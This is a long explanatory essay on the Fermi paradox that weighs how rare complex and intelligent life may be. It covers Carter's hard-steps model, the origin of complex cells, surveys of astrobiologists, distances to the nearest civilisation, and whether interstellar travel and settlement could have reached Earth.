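A planet's age may also be a poor guide to how far life there has evolved. In a study published in September 2026, Chris Doughty of Northern Arizona University and his colleagues propose that evolution keeps pace with the total carbon that photosynthesis has turned into living matter, rather than with time. *Is A Nearby Advanced Alien Civilization Out There Waiting To Pounce* (Cowing, 2026) gives the main figures. On Earth, photosynthesis fixed about 2.4 × 10²⁵ grams of carbon in the 3.2 billion years before efficient land plants evolved, and another 7 × 10²⁵ grams between then and the arrival of humans. By this measure, Earth was only a quarter of the way to humans when those plants appeared. The team then used climate simulations to estimate plant growth on 29 nearby planets that might have liquid water. One of them, TRAPPIST-1e,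 is several billion years older than Earth but would have fixed only 21 per cent as much carbon, because its star is dim and one side of the planet is permanently dark. That would put it at the microbial stage.

Doughty says that we can therefore "sleep well". His evidence for the carbon clock is that warm, wet regions of Earth have more plant growth and more species than cold, dry ones. This is weak evidence that more plant growth would have produced the first complex cell sooner, and the team could calibrate its clock on only one planet.

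### The Rare Earth view

In 2000 the palaeontologist Peter Ward and the astronomer Donald Brownlee published *Rare Earth: Why Complex Life Is Uncommon in the Universe*. They thought microbes might be common, because microbes on Earth thrive in boiling springs and deep inside rock. But animals need mild conditions that last for hundreds of millions of years. *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (Mills, Macalady and colleagues, 2024) summarises their view that planets like Earth are very rare and that animals evolve only through unlikely accidents, so Earth may be the only planet in the Milky Way with animal life.

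Ward and Brownlee's list of favorable conditions includes a large moon, which steadies the tilt of Earth's axis, and plate tectonics, the slow movement of the crust that recycles carbon and keeps the climate within bounds. A planet can be the right size and at the right distance from its star without either, so requiring them lowers s rather than N.

It is hard to say how much a need for plate tectonics, or for both oceans and continents, would lower the odds of intelligent life. Centauri Dreams' *Cellular Cosmic Isolation* (2026) points out that Venus has no plate tectonics, that Mars lost any it had early on, and that Europa and Enceladus have oceans but no continents. The essay supposes that between one in ten and one in five habitable worlds have lasting plate tectonics, and that the same range applies to having both oceans and continents. Together, these requirements would leave 1 to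 4 per cent of habitable worlds. The fractions are guesses, and even if they are right, 3 to 12 million of the galaxy's 300 million habitable planets would meet both requirements. Earth would be unique only if there were many requirements this strict.

Some of the requirements are also hard to reconcile. A reader's comment under Centauri Dreams' *Extraterrestrial Life* (2011) notes that Ward and Brownlee say violent climate swings promote complex life when ice ages or meteorites cause them, but treat such swings as an obstacle when the lack of a moon would cause them. Because we know of only one inhabited planet, it is easy to describe almost any feature of its history as a necessary condition.

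The biological half of the case is stronger, because we can at least count how often each innovation arose. Mills and colleagues surveyed proposed evolutionary bottlenecks and found that five come up most often: the origin of life, photosynthesis that releases oxygen, complex cells, animals, and *Homo sapiens*. The origin of life belongs to r. Finding microbes that arose independently of life on Earth would take it off the list, and the other four would have to account for any rarity of civilisations.

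### The origin of complex cells

Bacteria and archaea are small and have little internal structure. All animals, plants, fungi and seaweeds are made of more complex cells, which biologists call eukaryotic. These cells often have thousands of times the volume of a bacterium, and they keep their DNA inside a nucleus. Almost all of them contain mitochondria, small structures that use oxygen to release energy from food.

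Mitochondria descend from bacteria that once lived independently. They still multiply by dividing and carry some DNA of their own, which resembles bacterial DNA. But the genes that complex cells use to copy and read their main DNA look more like those of archaea. The usual explanation is that an archaeon, perhaps two billion years ago, took in a bacterium that survived inside it. Their descendants came to depend on each other. Most of the bacterium's genes were lost or moved into the host's DNA, so the host had to make proteins for the bacterium and deliver them through the bacterial membranes.

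Several facts suggest that the merger that produced complex cells was very improbable. Bacteria and archaea have lived side by side in enormous numbers for nearly the whole history of life, yet all known complex cells descend from a single ancestor, which already had a nucleus and mitochondria. Nobody has found a living intermediate, and no other bacteria or archaea have given rise to anything like an animal. The biochemists Nick Lane and William Martin propose that the reason is energy. A simple cell produces its energy at its outer membrane, and as the cell grows, its volume increases faster than its surface, so a large cell would run short. Mitochondria solve this problem by providing energy-producing membranes inside the cell. If Lane and Martin are right, no series of small improvements could have produced a large complex cell without the merger. Other biologists dispute their energy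 calculations.

The amoeba *Paulinella chromatophora* makes the merger look less exceptional. Plants and algae photosynthesise with bodies called plastids, which also descend from bacteria, captured more than a billion years ago. *Paulinella* acquired its photosynthetic bodies separately, from a different group of bacteria, only 90 to 140 million years ago. Biologists had long thought that such a capture happened only once. The amoeba's nucleus already contains genes for proteins that it sends into these bodies, a hallmark of a true organ of the cell. Mills and colleagues point out that only three species descended from this later capture are known, against more than half a million from the older one. If the three had lived and died out a billion years ago, palaeontologists would not know that a second capture had taken place.

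*Paulinella* is good evidence that captured bacteria can become permanent parts of their hosts more than once. It is much weaker evidence about the original merger, because *Paulinella* was already a complex cell and could swallow its prey whole, which an archaeon probably couldn't do. Bacteria do sometimes live inside other bacteria, as in insects called mealybugs, so swallowing isn't strictly necessary, but few cases are known.

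Similar mergers may have occurred and left no descendants. The palaeontologist Geerat Vermeij suggested that several partnerships between archaea and bacteria existed before the one that led to us, and some puzzling fossils from between 2.5 billion and 540 million years ago could be their remains. However, nobody has linked a particular fossil to a separate merger. The origin of complex cells remains the best candidate for a bottleneck between microbes and animals.

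### The other candidates

The ability to release oxygen from water may have evolved only once, in bacteria, and without it there would be no oxygen to breathe. But bacteria have evolved ways of living off light at least twice, using quite different pigments. One modelling study concluded that each of these two groups does best where the other does badly, so that together they leave no room for a third. That would explain why light-harvesting has evolved so rarely.

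Many-celled bodies seem easier to evolve. At least four groups of organisms with complex cells besides animals, including land plants and some fungi, have evolved bodies of comparable complexity. As far as anyone knows, only animals did so with cells that can engulf other cells, an ability they use for feeding, immunity and development. Plants and fungi have stiff cell walls that prevent engulfing. Animal-like bodies may therefore have evolved only once.

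The last candidate is human-level intelligence. Crows use tools, wolves and dogs follow another animal's gaze, and octopuses, whose last common ancestor with us was probably a tiny worm, solve puzzles. Mills and colleagues find no mental ability that is unique to humans. Neanderthals came close to being a second technological species, and modern humans may have driven them to extinction. Still, of the many millions of animal species that have lived, humans are the only one known to have built radios.

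### The hard-steps model

Carter's 1983 paper, whose argument about the origin of life appeared in the previous section, was mainly about intelligence. He noticed that humans evolved about halfway through the Sun's ten-billion-year lifetime. How long evolution takes depends on biology, and the Sun's lifetime depends on nuclear physics, so it is odd that the two times are so close.

Carter considered how long intelligence would typically take to evolve on a planet like ours. If it took much less time than the Sun lasts, we would expect to find ourselves on a much younger Earth. If it took about the same time, the match would be a coincidence. If it typically took far longer, intelligence would not evolve on nearly all planets, but observers on the few exceptions would find that their evolution had taken up much of the available time. Carter chose this last explanation and concluded that our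 evolution required one or more hard steps, transitions whose expected waiting time is much longer than a planet stays habitable.

Suppose the planet stays habitable for a time T and each step happens at random at a constant rate λ, so its expected wait is 1/λ. The chance that one step happens within T is 1 − e^(−λT), which is very nearly λT when the expected wait is much longer than T.

If n such steps could happen in any order, the chance that all of them happen within T would be the λT of each step multiplied together. But they have to happen in one particular order, since there can't be animals before there are complex cells. A hard step that does happen within T is about equally likely to happen at any point in it, so all the possible orders are equally likely. There are n! of them (n! means 1 × 2 × … × n), and only one is right. This gives:

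P ≈ (λ₁ × λ₂ × … × λₙ) × Tⁿ / n!

If three steps each have an expected wait of 100 billion years and a planet stays habitable for 5 billion, λT is 0.05 for each step. Multiplying the three values gives 0.000125, and dividing by 3! (6) gives a probability of about 0.00002, or 2 in 100,000.

In this example, three hard steps aren't enough to make us alone in the galaxy. With 30 million microbial worlds, a chance of 2 in 100,000 per world yields about 600 civilisations over the galaxy's history. If the expected waits are 100 times longer, at 10 trillion years each, the chance falls by a factor of a million and the expected number is 0.0006. The reply therefore works only if the steps are about this hard or there are more than three of them.

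We can't tell from Earth's history which kind we had. A hard step that succeeds could have happened at any point in T, so the n steps divide T into n + 1 gaps that are equal on average, however much the steps differ in difficulty. A step with an expected wait of 100 billion years would leave the same record on a successful planet as one with an expected wait of a trillion trillion years.

The record gives a hint about the number of steps. If n steps occur in a habitable period of length T, the average gap is T/(n + 1), and the last gap is the time between the arrival of observers and the end of that period. Carter thought that half of the Sun's ten billion years remained, which suggests a single step, and he allowed for two at most. Later models suggest that the brightening Sun will make Earth uninhabitable for plants in 1.0 to 1.9 billion years. Since Earth is 4.6 billion years old, that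 suggests between two and five steps.

The five popular candidates are about as far apart on average as the model predicts, but their spacing is, if anything, more regular than it leads us to expect. They come 0.84 billion years apart on average, and five hard steps in 5.6 billion years should average 0.93. The longest gap is only two or three times the shortest, and Mills and colleagues accept that this regularity makes the model more plausible. But the model predicts equal gaps only as an average over many planets. On any one planet the gaps should be very uneven, like those between raindrops landing along a wire. With four gaps between five steps, the longest would be within three times the shortest only about one time in ten.

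### Were the steps hard at all?

Mills and colleagues, who include geobiologists and astronomers, offer an alternative in which there are no hard steps. They object that supporters of Carter's model treat an innovation as improbable if it appears only once in the tree of life, when there are other ways that could happen. They don't claim to have disproved the model.

One possible reason an innovation appeared only once is that the first success prevented a second. Once oxygen-releasing bacteria had filled the sunlit oceans, any new lineage that evolved the same ability would have had to compete with bacteria that had been adapting for millions of years. A successful innovation can also destroy the conditions in which it arose. Life probably began in an atmosphere without oxygen, and by producing oxygen it made a second origin of life much harder.

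Another possibility is that innovations that seem unique evolved more than once, but the other cases have vanished. Vermeij compared seemingly unique innovations with ones known to have evolved repeatedly, and found that the unique ones are significantly more likely to be older than 540 million years, as we would expect if evidence is lost over time. He also looked at animal groups that had separately evolved the same feature, such as a tooth on the shell that some sea snails use to attack prey. Between 50 and 75 per cent of the groups with a fossil record had five species or fewer, so they could easily have died out without trace.

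These explanations deal with why a step happened only once, but not with why it took so long to happen at all. For that, Mills and colleagues turn to the environment, and above all to oxygen. They give the following figures:

| Stage | Oxygen needed, as a share of today's level | When the air reached it |
|---|---|---|
| Complex cells | 0.001 to 0.4 per cent | About 2.4 to 2.2 billion years ago, perhaps earlier in places |
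| Animals | Perhaps 0.1 to 1 per cent | Disputed: long before the first animals, or only shortly before |
| Humans | 53 to 59 per cent, judging by the highest settlements | Reliably from 420 to 400 million years ago |
| Fire, and industry based on it | About 88 per cent | At about the same time |

On these figures, people could have lived on Earth for only the last 9 per cent of its history. Carter had said it was hard to think of a reason why intelligence should have been greatly delayed, but this is a good reason. Stevenson and Barrs make a related criticism in *Re-evaluating the probability of the emergence of intelligence using suitable terrestrial data*. They argue that intelligence requires a high metabolic rate, so the time it took to evolve should not be measured from the origin of life, when no organism could have powered a large brain.

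A lack of oxygen clearly ruled out complex cells in the first two billion years. Whether it also delayed animals is an open question, because by some estimates there was enough oxygen for them hundreds of millions of years before they appeared. In one experiment, clusters of yeast grew larger with no oxygen or with 72 per cent of today's level, but stayed close to their original size at 27 per cent, so a little oxygen may have held back large bodies. Unlike yeast, the ancestors of animals probably had whip-like hairs that moved water past them, so they may have avoided this problem.

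A larger difficulty is that Carter's coincidence remains even if oxygen set the pace. We still need to explain why oxygen took about four billion years to build up in the air of a planet that would be habitable for five or six billion. The chemistry of rocks has as little to do with the Sun's lifetime as the speed of evolution does. Perhaps the timing was luck, or perhaps oxygen usually takes longer to build up than planets stay habitable, in which case its rise was itself a hard step. Mills and colleagues acknowledge this possibility. They think the rise was probably only a matter of time once the right bacteria existed, but that oxygen might build up more slowly, or never, on a planet with a different composition.

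Astronomers may be able to settle part of this question with telescopes. If there are no hard steps, then old Earth-like planets should commonly have oxygen-rich air, and technosignatures should be common on the oldest. If life starts easily but oxygen-releasing photosynthesis is hard, astronomers should find many planets with the gases of early Earth and very few with oxygen. Either result would constrain s far more than a fossil on Mars could. A hard step after the rise of oxygen, such as the origin of complex cells, would be more difficult to detect from a distance.

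### Replies and rival estimates in 2026

The critique has made some researchers more careful. *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture* (2026), for instance, mentions it when defending a very simple model of how civilisations might spread, which makes no assumptions about how they evolved.

Prokopenko, Ay and colleagues (2026) respond directly in *Algorithmic bottlenecks in evolution*. They keep the idea of rare transitions but replace the usual list with two, the origin of the genetic code and the origin of symbolic language, much as Carter had first suggested. They argue that in both cases a code is useless without something to interpret it. Only a cell's molecular machinery can read its genes, but the genes contain the instructions for building that machinery. The code and its reader had to develop together, with enough feedback to keep them matched. Prokopenko and colleagues use game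 theory to argue that the route to such a match may be very narrow, so that most evolving systems leave it and settle into something stable but more limited.

If they are right, these two transitions are hard because of how codes work. The idea is still a conjecture, and it gives no probabilities. It also creates a problem for the reply, because any microbes with a genetic code would already have passed the first bottleneck, so the language bottleneck alone would have to make civilisations rare. The objection about crowding out applies to language too, because a species that talks can easily prevent a second talking species from emerging.

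Estimates in two other papers differ widely. In January, Clarke (2026), in *Analysis of Potential Great Filter Events in Earth's Evolutionary History*, concluded that we may be alone in the observable universe. In February, *Constraining the Lifespan of Intelligent Technological Civilization in the Galaxy* (2026) assumed that evolution eventually produces an industrial species on every habitable planet, in about four billion years, which amounts to setting s to 1. Its justification is that the total time for all the steps is finite. But a finite time can still be much longer than a planet stays habitable, as in the hard-steps model.

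*Revisiting the Fermi Paradox* (November 2026) models a planet as moving at random through four states, from no life to primitive life, intelligent life and a space age. It leaves the time required to produce life as an adjustable number rather than choosing a value. That is a reasonable way to handle ignorance, but the results can be no better than the numbers put in.

### Is it inconsistent to say that microbes are common and intelligence rare?

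von Hegner (2024), in *Terrestrial Life in Light of the Copernican Principle*, objects that the reply contradicts itself. Microbiologists increasingly recognise that microbes can make decisions, anticipate changes and solve problems, and he takes these to be characteristics of intelligence. If microbes are intelligent and microbes are common, then intelligence is common. In *Intelligent Characteristics of Potential Microbial Life During the LHB* (2024) he calls the view he is attacking the "disparitas conjecture".

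The argument uses "intelligence" in two senses. A bacterium that compares two concentrations and swims towards food could fairly be said to make a decision, but it can't build a radio or a spacecraft. If we replace "intelligence" with "civilisation", the claim is that r is high and s is low, which is not contradictory. Earth had plenty of microbes and no civilisation for almost four billion years.

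A weaker version of the objection is that intelligence may have fewer obstacles to overcome than a list of separate steps suggests, because the simplest cells may already contain the raw materials of a brain. Mills and colleagues note that microbes sense their surroundings partly through electrical changes in their membranes, and that nerve cells later developed from the same ability. If so, we would have a reason to raise s somewhat, but we would still need to know how often those raw materials become a brain.

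### Convergent evolution

The palaeontologist Simon Conway Morris makes a better argument for a high s, based on how common convergent evolution is. Octopuses and vertebrates, for example, both have camera-like eyes with a lens and a retina, although their common ancestor did not. Image-forming eyes have evolved perhaps 40 times in all. Conway Morris thinks that there are few workable designs and that evolution reaches them repeatedly, so something like human intelligence was bound to appear eventually.

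The founders of modern evolutionary theory had looked at the same record and disagreed. Tipler (2007), in *Intelligent Life in Cosmology*, reports that George Gaylord Simpson, Theodosius Dobzhansky and Ernst Mayr all considered the evolution of intelligent life exceedingly improbable. Mayr accepted that eyes were likely to evolve, because they had evolved many times. In his debate with the astronomer Carl Sagan, which *Ernst Mayr and Carl Sagan debate about the probability of intelligent life* (2010) gives in Spanish, he granted that there were huge numbers of planets but doubted that an inhabited one was likely to produce higher intelligence and technology.

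Convergence partly supports Conway Morris. Large brains, tool use and complex societies have each evolved in several lineages, so they are probably not flukes. But technology has appeared only once. Conway Morris could answer that the first species to develop it occupies the whole niche, and he has described how established organisms hold the "high ground" against newcomers. However, Australia, Madagascar and New Zealand each spent tens of millions of years largely cut off from other land, and no technological species evolved there even though none was present to prevent it. A commenter at Centauri Dreams compares intelligence to an elephant's trunk, which is very useful to elephants but hardly something evolution was heading for.

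Nearly all the examples also come from animals. Crows, octopuses and apes inherited nerve cells, muscles and complex cells from common ancestors. Their similarities suggest that a planet with animals has a fair chance of producing clever ones, but they aren't evidence about whether a planet with bacteria will produce animals. The strongest candidate for a bottleneck lies between bacteria and animals.

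The title of Conway Morris's 2003 book, *Life's Solution: Inevitable Humans in a Lonely Universe*, reflects his view that intelligence is nearly certain once life exists, but that life itself might hardly ever start. He paired a high s with a very low r, the reverse of the reply's pairing. On his view, the discovery of independent microbes would be alarming, because it would remove the only thing keeping the number of civilisations low.

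### What astrobiologists think

In *Surveys of the scientific community on the existence of extraterrestrial life*, Vickers, Gardiner and colleagues asked researchers in 2024 whether they agreed that basic, complex and intelligent life are likely to exist beyond Earth. Of the 1,176 astrobiologists they emailed about basic life, 521 answered. About 37 per cent replied to the questions on complex and intelligent life.

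| It is likely that there exists, somewhere in the universe, extraterrestrial… | Astrobiologists who agreed |
|---|---|
| life of at least a basic kind | 86.6 per cent |
| life much larger and more complex than bacteria | 67.4 per cent |
| life with mental abilities comparable or superior to ours | 58.2 per cent |

Agreement fell by 19 points between basic and complex life but by only 9 between complex and intelligent life, a statistically significant difference. Astrobiologists apparently see a bigger leap from bacteria to complex organisms than from complex organisms to intelligent life, which fits the evidence about complex cells. Only 10.2 per cent disagreed that intelligent life is likely, and nearly a third were neutral, perhaps because they preferred not to speculate.

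Of the 534 scientists from other fields who responded to the survey, 88.4 per cent also thought basic life likely, although they were somewhat more willing than astrobiologists to disagree outright. This counts against the common suspicion that people become astrobiologists because they already believe in aliens. Vickers and colleagues also found no significant difference between physicists and biologists, despite another common suspicion that physicists are impressed by the number of planets while biologists, like Mayr, are impressed by the obstacles.

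They recommend only moderate confidence that even basic life exists elsewhere, because wide agreement means less when little evidence supports it. One anonymous reviewer thought even moderate confidence was too high, because there was effectively no evidence.

The results challenge the reply less than they seem to, because of the phrase "somewhere in the universe". An astrobiologist might think that r is one in ten and s is one in a trillion. With 10¹⁸ habitable planets in the observable universe, she would expect about 100,000 civilisations and would agree with all three statements. But she would expect only 0.00003 civilisations in the Milky Way, so she could tell anyone worried about Martian microbes that we are very probably the only civilisation in the galaxy.

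## How far away would the nearest civilisation be, and could it reach us?

The reply's fourth premise is that civilisations are very far away, and its fifth is that distance prevents contact. These premises matter only if s is high enough for the galaxy to have produced at least a few other civilisations. In that case, the nearest would probably be thousands of light-years away, but it is much less certain that the distance would stop it from reaching us.

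### The distance to the nearest neighbour

Suppose that planets with microbes lie at random in space, with an average density of n per cubic light-year. A sphere of radius d around the Sun has a volume of (4/3)πd³, so it contains (4/3)πnd³ of them on average. The chance that it contains none, which is also the chance that the nearest one is further away than d, is:

e^(−(4/3)πnd³)

Adding up this chance over all distances gives the mean distance to the nearest one:

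mean distance ≈ 0.55 × n^(−1/3)

*The Fermi Paradox and the Aurora Effect* (Carroll-Nellenback, Frank and colleagues, 2019) derives the same formula for a model of settlement between the stars. There are about 0.004 stars per cubic light-year near the Sun, so the formula predicts a distance of 3.5 light-years from a star to its nearest neighbour. This is fairly close to the Sun's actual distance of 4.2 light-years. If one star in 100 has a planet with microbes, n is 0.00004 and the nearest such planet is about 16 light-years away. If there are 30 million microbial worlds, as in the earlier illustration, or about one for every 3,300 stars, the nearest is about 50 light-years away.

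The formula breaks down for things as rare as civilisations. If one star in a billion has one, it gives about 3,500 light-years, but the disc of the Milky Way is only one or two thousand light-years thick, so most of a sphere that size lies outside the disc, where there are few stars. At such distances it is better to treat the galaxy as flat. If there are σ civilisations per square light-year, the chance that a circle of radius d contains none is e^(−πσd²). Tsumura (2026), in *The contact frontier in Galactic civilization networks*, uses this expression for the chance that a civilisation is isolated. The mean distance that follows from it is:

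mean distance = 0.5 / √σ

If 100 billion stars are spread evenly over a disc 100,000 light-years across and one in a billion has a civilisation, there are 100 civilisations, and the nearest is about 4,400 light-years away. But the Sun is well outside the crowded centre, and with the density Tsumura adopts for our part of the disc, about 7.5 stars per square light-year, the distance rises to 5,800 light-years.

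| Share of stars that have one now | Number in the galaxy | Mean distance to the nearest | Journey at a tenth of light speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1 billion | 16 light-years | 160 years |
| 1 in a million | 100,000 | 350 light-years | 3,500 years |
| 1 in a billion | 100 | 4,400 light-years | 44,000 years |
| 1 in 10 billion | 10 | 14,000 light-years | 140,000 years |

The nearest civilisation could, by chance, be closer than average. In the flat disc, there is about an 18 per cent chance that it is less than half the mean distance away, and about a 4 per cent chance that it is more than twice the mean distance away. Even so, if one star in 100 has microbes and one in a billion has a civilisation, the nearest civilisation is typically more than 250 times as far away as the nearest microbes. Premise 4 is therefore sound if civilisations are even roughly this rare.

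### How lifetimes thin the numbers

The table counts only civilisations that exist at the same time. Their number is the rate at which they appear multiplied by how long they last. *Some Thoughts on the Future of Technosignature Searches* (2026) gives a deliberately generous example in which a new civilisation appears in the galaxy every year. If each lasts 1,000 years, about 1,000 would exist now, or one for every 100 million stars. The paper puts the nearest at several thousand light-years away, although the flat-disc formula gives about 1,400. It adds that about ten billion civilisations would have appeared over the galaxy's history, and nearly all of them would now be gone.

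If civilisations have shorter lifetimes, conversation becomes hopeless. *The Astrobiological Copernican Weak and Strong Limits for Extraterrestrial Intelligent Life* (2020) assumes that civilisations arise on suitable planets at about the age Earth is now, and that each communicates for 100 years. On its strictest assumptions, there are 36 in the galaxy (error range 4 to 211), and the nearest could be as far as 17,000 light-years away. A message from there would reach us long after its senders had stopped transmitting.

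We could still hear a civilisation that no longer exists, because its signals keep travelling. To get an answer, the sender has to survive the signal's round trip, so the other civilisation must be within half the distance light travels in the sender's lifetime. Tsumura (2026), in *Spacetime Contactability in Galactic Civilization Networks*, calculates the effect of this limit in a galaxy where civilisations come and go at different times. When signals can be detected from farther away than light travels in a civilisation's lifetime, a civilisation may hear several others but on average complete less than one exchange.

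Isolation depends much more on how long civilisations last than on how often they arise. When they last longer, more of them exist at once, so they are closer together, and each has more time to cover the distance. In Tsumura's flat-disc model, the expected number of neighbours that a light signal can reach within one lifetime grows as the cube of the lifetime, so civilisations that last ten times as long have 1,000 times as many neighbours within reach. At an optimistic birth rate of three civilisations every 200 years, the expected number reaches one when they last about 6,100 years, or about 28,000 years for ships travelling at a tenth of light speed. If civilisations appeared 1,000 times less often, they would need to last only ten times as long to have the same number of neighbours within reach.

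### Scherf and Lammer's estimate

A widely reported estimate puts the nearest civilisation about 33,000 light-years away. It comes from *How common are biological ETIs in the Galaxy?*, a 2025 conference presentation by Scherf and Lammer of the Austrian Academy of Sciences. (ETI stands for extraterrestrial intelligence.) They also calculated that civilisations must last at least 280,000 years on average for even one other to exist at the same time as ours.

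Scherf and Lammer start from the conditions a technological species would need. Its planet must have dry land, plate tectonics and air made mostly of nitrogen and oxygen, with at least 18 per cent oxygen so that fires can burn. It also needs the right amount of carbon dioxide, because too little ends photosynthesis and helps the atmosphere escape into space, while too much poisons animals or overheats the planet. In their model, air with 10 per cent carbon dioxide can support a biosphere for up to 4.2 billion years, and air with 1 per cent for 3.1 billion. Technology took about 4.5 billion years to appear on Earth, which means many biospheres would end before technology appeared. The figure of 280,000 years is for the more favourable case of 10 per cent.

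The required lifetime depends on an estimate of the number of suitable planets, which the two published with Laurenz Sproß in *Eta-Earth Revisited II* (2024). They estimated that the galaxy's disc has at most 250,000 such planets with 10 per cent carbon dioxide, but the error range runs from about 10,000 to 7.4 million. If the 280,000 years comes from the central figure, the required lifetime would be under 10,000 years at the top of the range and 7 million years at the bottom.

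The figure of 33,000 light-years depends mostly on the assumption that there is only one other civilisation. A star picked at random from the disc is about 30,000 light-years from the Sun on average, so any calculation with a single neighbour will put it at roughly that distance. With ten neighbours, the nearest would be much closer. Scherf says that for ten others to exist alongside us, civilisations would have to last more than 10 million years. It is hard to see why ten times as many civilisations would need lifetimes more than 35 times as long, and the conference abstract doesn't give the calculation. Centauri Dreams' *SETI Odds and Ends* (2025) noted that there was then no full paper to check.

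Scherf and Lammer present their number of civilisations as a maximum because it leaves out the chances that life starts, that photosynthesis and many-celled organisms evolve, and that an intelligent species develops technology. Including any of these would lower the number. But the maximum applies only to life that breathes air like ours, and they acknowledge that life elsewhere might tolerate different air.

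Their two main figures also create a problem for premise 5, because a civilisation that lasts 280,000 years has time to travel 28,000 light-years at a tenth of light speed, which is most of the way here.

### What it takes to cross the gap

Voyager 1, which left Earth in 1977, is moving away from the Sun at about 17 kilometres per second. At that speed it would take about 75,000 years to cover the distance to the nearest star, and 78 million years to cover 4,400 light-years.

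A ship travelling at a tenth of light speed could reach the nearest star in 42 years, but it would need a lot of energy, because kinetic energy grows with the square of the speed. Each kilogram moving that fast carries about 4.5 × 10¹⁴ joules, as much as about seven Hiroshima bombs. A ship of 1,000 tonnes would carry roughly as much energy as humanity uses in eight or nine months, and getting it to that speed would take even more, because no real engine turns all of its fuel's energy into motion.

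The ship must then get rid of all that energy to stop. If it brakes with a rocket, it has to carry the braking fuel from the start, which makes it much heavier to accelerate. Suppose its exhaust leaves at 3 per cent of light speed, which is far beyond any chemical rocket but perhaps possible with nuclear fusion. To reach a tenth of light speed, the ship must weigh 28 times as much at launch as it does without fuel. If it also has to stop, it must weigh nearly 800 times as much (28 × 28). Large magnetic sails that drag against the thin gas between the stars might reduce the fuel needed.

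Dust is another danger. At a tenth of light speed, a grain weighing a millionth of a gram would strike with the energy of about 100 grams of TNT. Most interstellar grains are much smaller and would wear a shield away gradually, but the longer the voyage, the more likely the ship is to hit a large one.

The ship also has to keep working. A part with a 1 per cent chance of failing each year has a 66 per cent chance of lasting through a 42-year voyage, but practically no chance of lasting 44,000 years. A civilisation would therefore need ships that can repair themselves, or would have to travel in short hops and rebuild at each stop.

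Slower ships need much less energy, brake more easily and take less damage from dust, but they have to last longer. These engineering problems are very hard, and most civilisations that try to solve them may well fail, but solving them doesn't require breaking a law of physics.

### Why there has been enough time

The main objection to premise 5 is that the galaxy is old enough for even slow travellers to have crossed it. It is about 13 billion years old, and a ship at a tenth of light speed could cross its roughly 100,000 light-years in a million years. According to *The Search for Technosignatures* (2026), a civilisation that travelled continuously at that speed could have crossed the galaxy 4,500 times since Earth formed.

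Visiting the stars along the way takes far more travel than just crossing the galaxy. Rahvar and Rouhani (2026), in *Constraints on the Lifespan of Intelligent Technological Civilizations in the Galaxy*, imagine a single ship moving at random from star to star at a tenth of light speed. It would need about 100 billion years, or seven times the age of the universe, to explore a tenth of the galaxy's stars. With enough ships, the time falls to about a million years. The objection therefore holds only if a civilisation has some way to produce an enormous fleet.

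In 1975 the astronomer Michael Hart proposed that a civilisation would spread through the galaxy in stages. It would send ships to the nearest stars, and each settlement would grow until it could send out ships of its own, so the settled region would expand in every direction. If nobody paused between voyages, the frontier would advance as fast as the ships. At a tenth of light speed, it would cross 65,000 light-years, enough to cover most of the galaxy, in 650,000 years. If each pause lasted as long as a voyage, the frontier would move half as fast and take 1.3 million years. Centauri Dreams' *The Intergalactic Fermi Problem* (2026) gives Hart's upper limit as 2 million years.

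The pauses might be much longer than that. *A joint analysis of the Drake equation and the Fermi paradox* (2013) distinguishes the speed of the ships from the speed of the frontier, which also depends on how long each settlement takes to prepare. If each hop covers a distance d at speed v and each pause lasts a time t, then:

frontier speed = d / (d/v + t)

Crossing 65,000 light-years in hops of 10 light-years takes 6,500 hops. A pause of 10,000 years after each hop, about the time since farming began on Earth, would stretch the crossing to 66 million years. Each pause would have to last about two million years for the crossing to take as long as the galaxy has existed.

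The number of stars would not be an obstacle either, because settlements can multiply. Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues point out that about 36 doublings are enough to turn one settled system into 100 billion. Even if each doubling took 270 million years, the galaxy would fill up in about 10 billion years.

In 1980 the physicist Frank Tipler considered self-replicating space probes instead of settlers. Each probe would travel to a star, mine an asteroid, build several copies of itself and send them to other stars to do the same. The mathematician John von Neumann had already worked out in theory how a machine could reproduce. The civilisation would have to build only the first probe. Since the probes don't need habitable planets or a growing population, they could spread faster than settlers.

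Tipler's version also means that short lifetimes protect us less than they seemed to. A civilisation that lasts 1,000 years can't send anyone across the galaxy, but its probes could keep spreading after it has died out. We would then have to consider every civilisation that has ever existed in the galaxy, not just the few that exist now.

Nobody has built a self-replicating probe. Ellery (2025), in *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System*, argues that humanity could develop the technology soon, perhaps before it has engines for interstellar flight. A reader commenting at Centauri Dreams objects that nobody knows whether a real machine could survive the journey, or whether copies of copies would gradually stop working. A line of probes crossing the galaxy in hops of 10 light-years would need thousands of successive generations. Bacteria have reproduced for far more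 generations than that, which shows that copying can continue almost indefinitely. But bacteria have also evolved, and nobody could be sure how the probes would change.

### Slow settlement

In 1981 William Newman and Carl Sagan replied to Hart that settlement would spread by slow diffusion. They assumed that a planet sends out ships only once it is well populated, so the frontier can't move faster than new populations grow. An earlier simulation by Eric Jones had used the same idea and found that the frontier advanced at 6 per cent of the speed of the ships. If the ships travelled at a tenth of light speed, the frontier would still cross the galaxy in less than 20 million years. Newman and Sagan chose much lower rates of population growth because they thought a civilisation has to control its numbers to last. The time needed to settle the galaxy then approached or exceeded the galaxy's age.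 They also expected civilisations to eventually lose interest in settling new worlds. If that happened within three million years, we wouldn't expect settlers to have reached Earth.

Overcrowding probably would not drive settlement. A ship carrying a few thousand people would not relieve a planet of billions, and most human migrations have had other causes. The calculation also doesn't apply to Tipler's probes, which don't depend on population growth. Sagan and Newman replied in 1983 that no civilisation would build machines so dangerous and hard to control, and that some civilisations might build other machines to hunt them. *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture* cites a 2019 study which found that these hunters would generally have little effect on the number of probes.

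*The Sustainability Solution to the Fermi Paradox* (2009), a more recent version of the argument for slow growth, suggests that exponential growth exhausts a civilisation's resources. On this view, civilisations that expand quickly collapse, and those that survive expand too slowly to have reached us. This may well describe most civilisations, but slow growth protects us only if there is no exception among all the civilisations and settlements in the galaxy over billions of years. The astronomer Jason Wright and his colleagues use the term "monocultural fallacy" for explaining the absence of visitors by assuming that all civilisations behave the same way.

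### Patchy settlement

In 1998 the engineer Geoffrey Landis offered an explanation that allows settlements to differ. He used percolation theory, which is also used to study whether water can pass through porous rock. In his model, ships have a limited range, and each new settlement either goes on to settle its neighbours or permanently stops. Expansion eventually dies out if too few settlements continue, and fills nearly everything within reach if many do. Near the threshold between these outcomes, settlement can spread a very long way and still leave large empty regions enclosed by settlements that have stopped. On a simple grid in which each star has six neighbours, the threshold is reached when about 31 per cent of settlements continue. Earth could be in one of the empty regions, even if the galaxy has many settlers and they don't all behave the same way.

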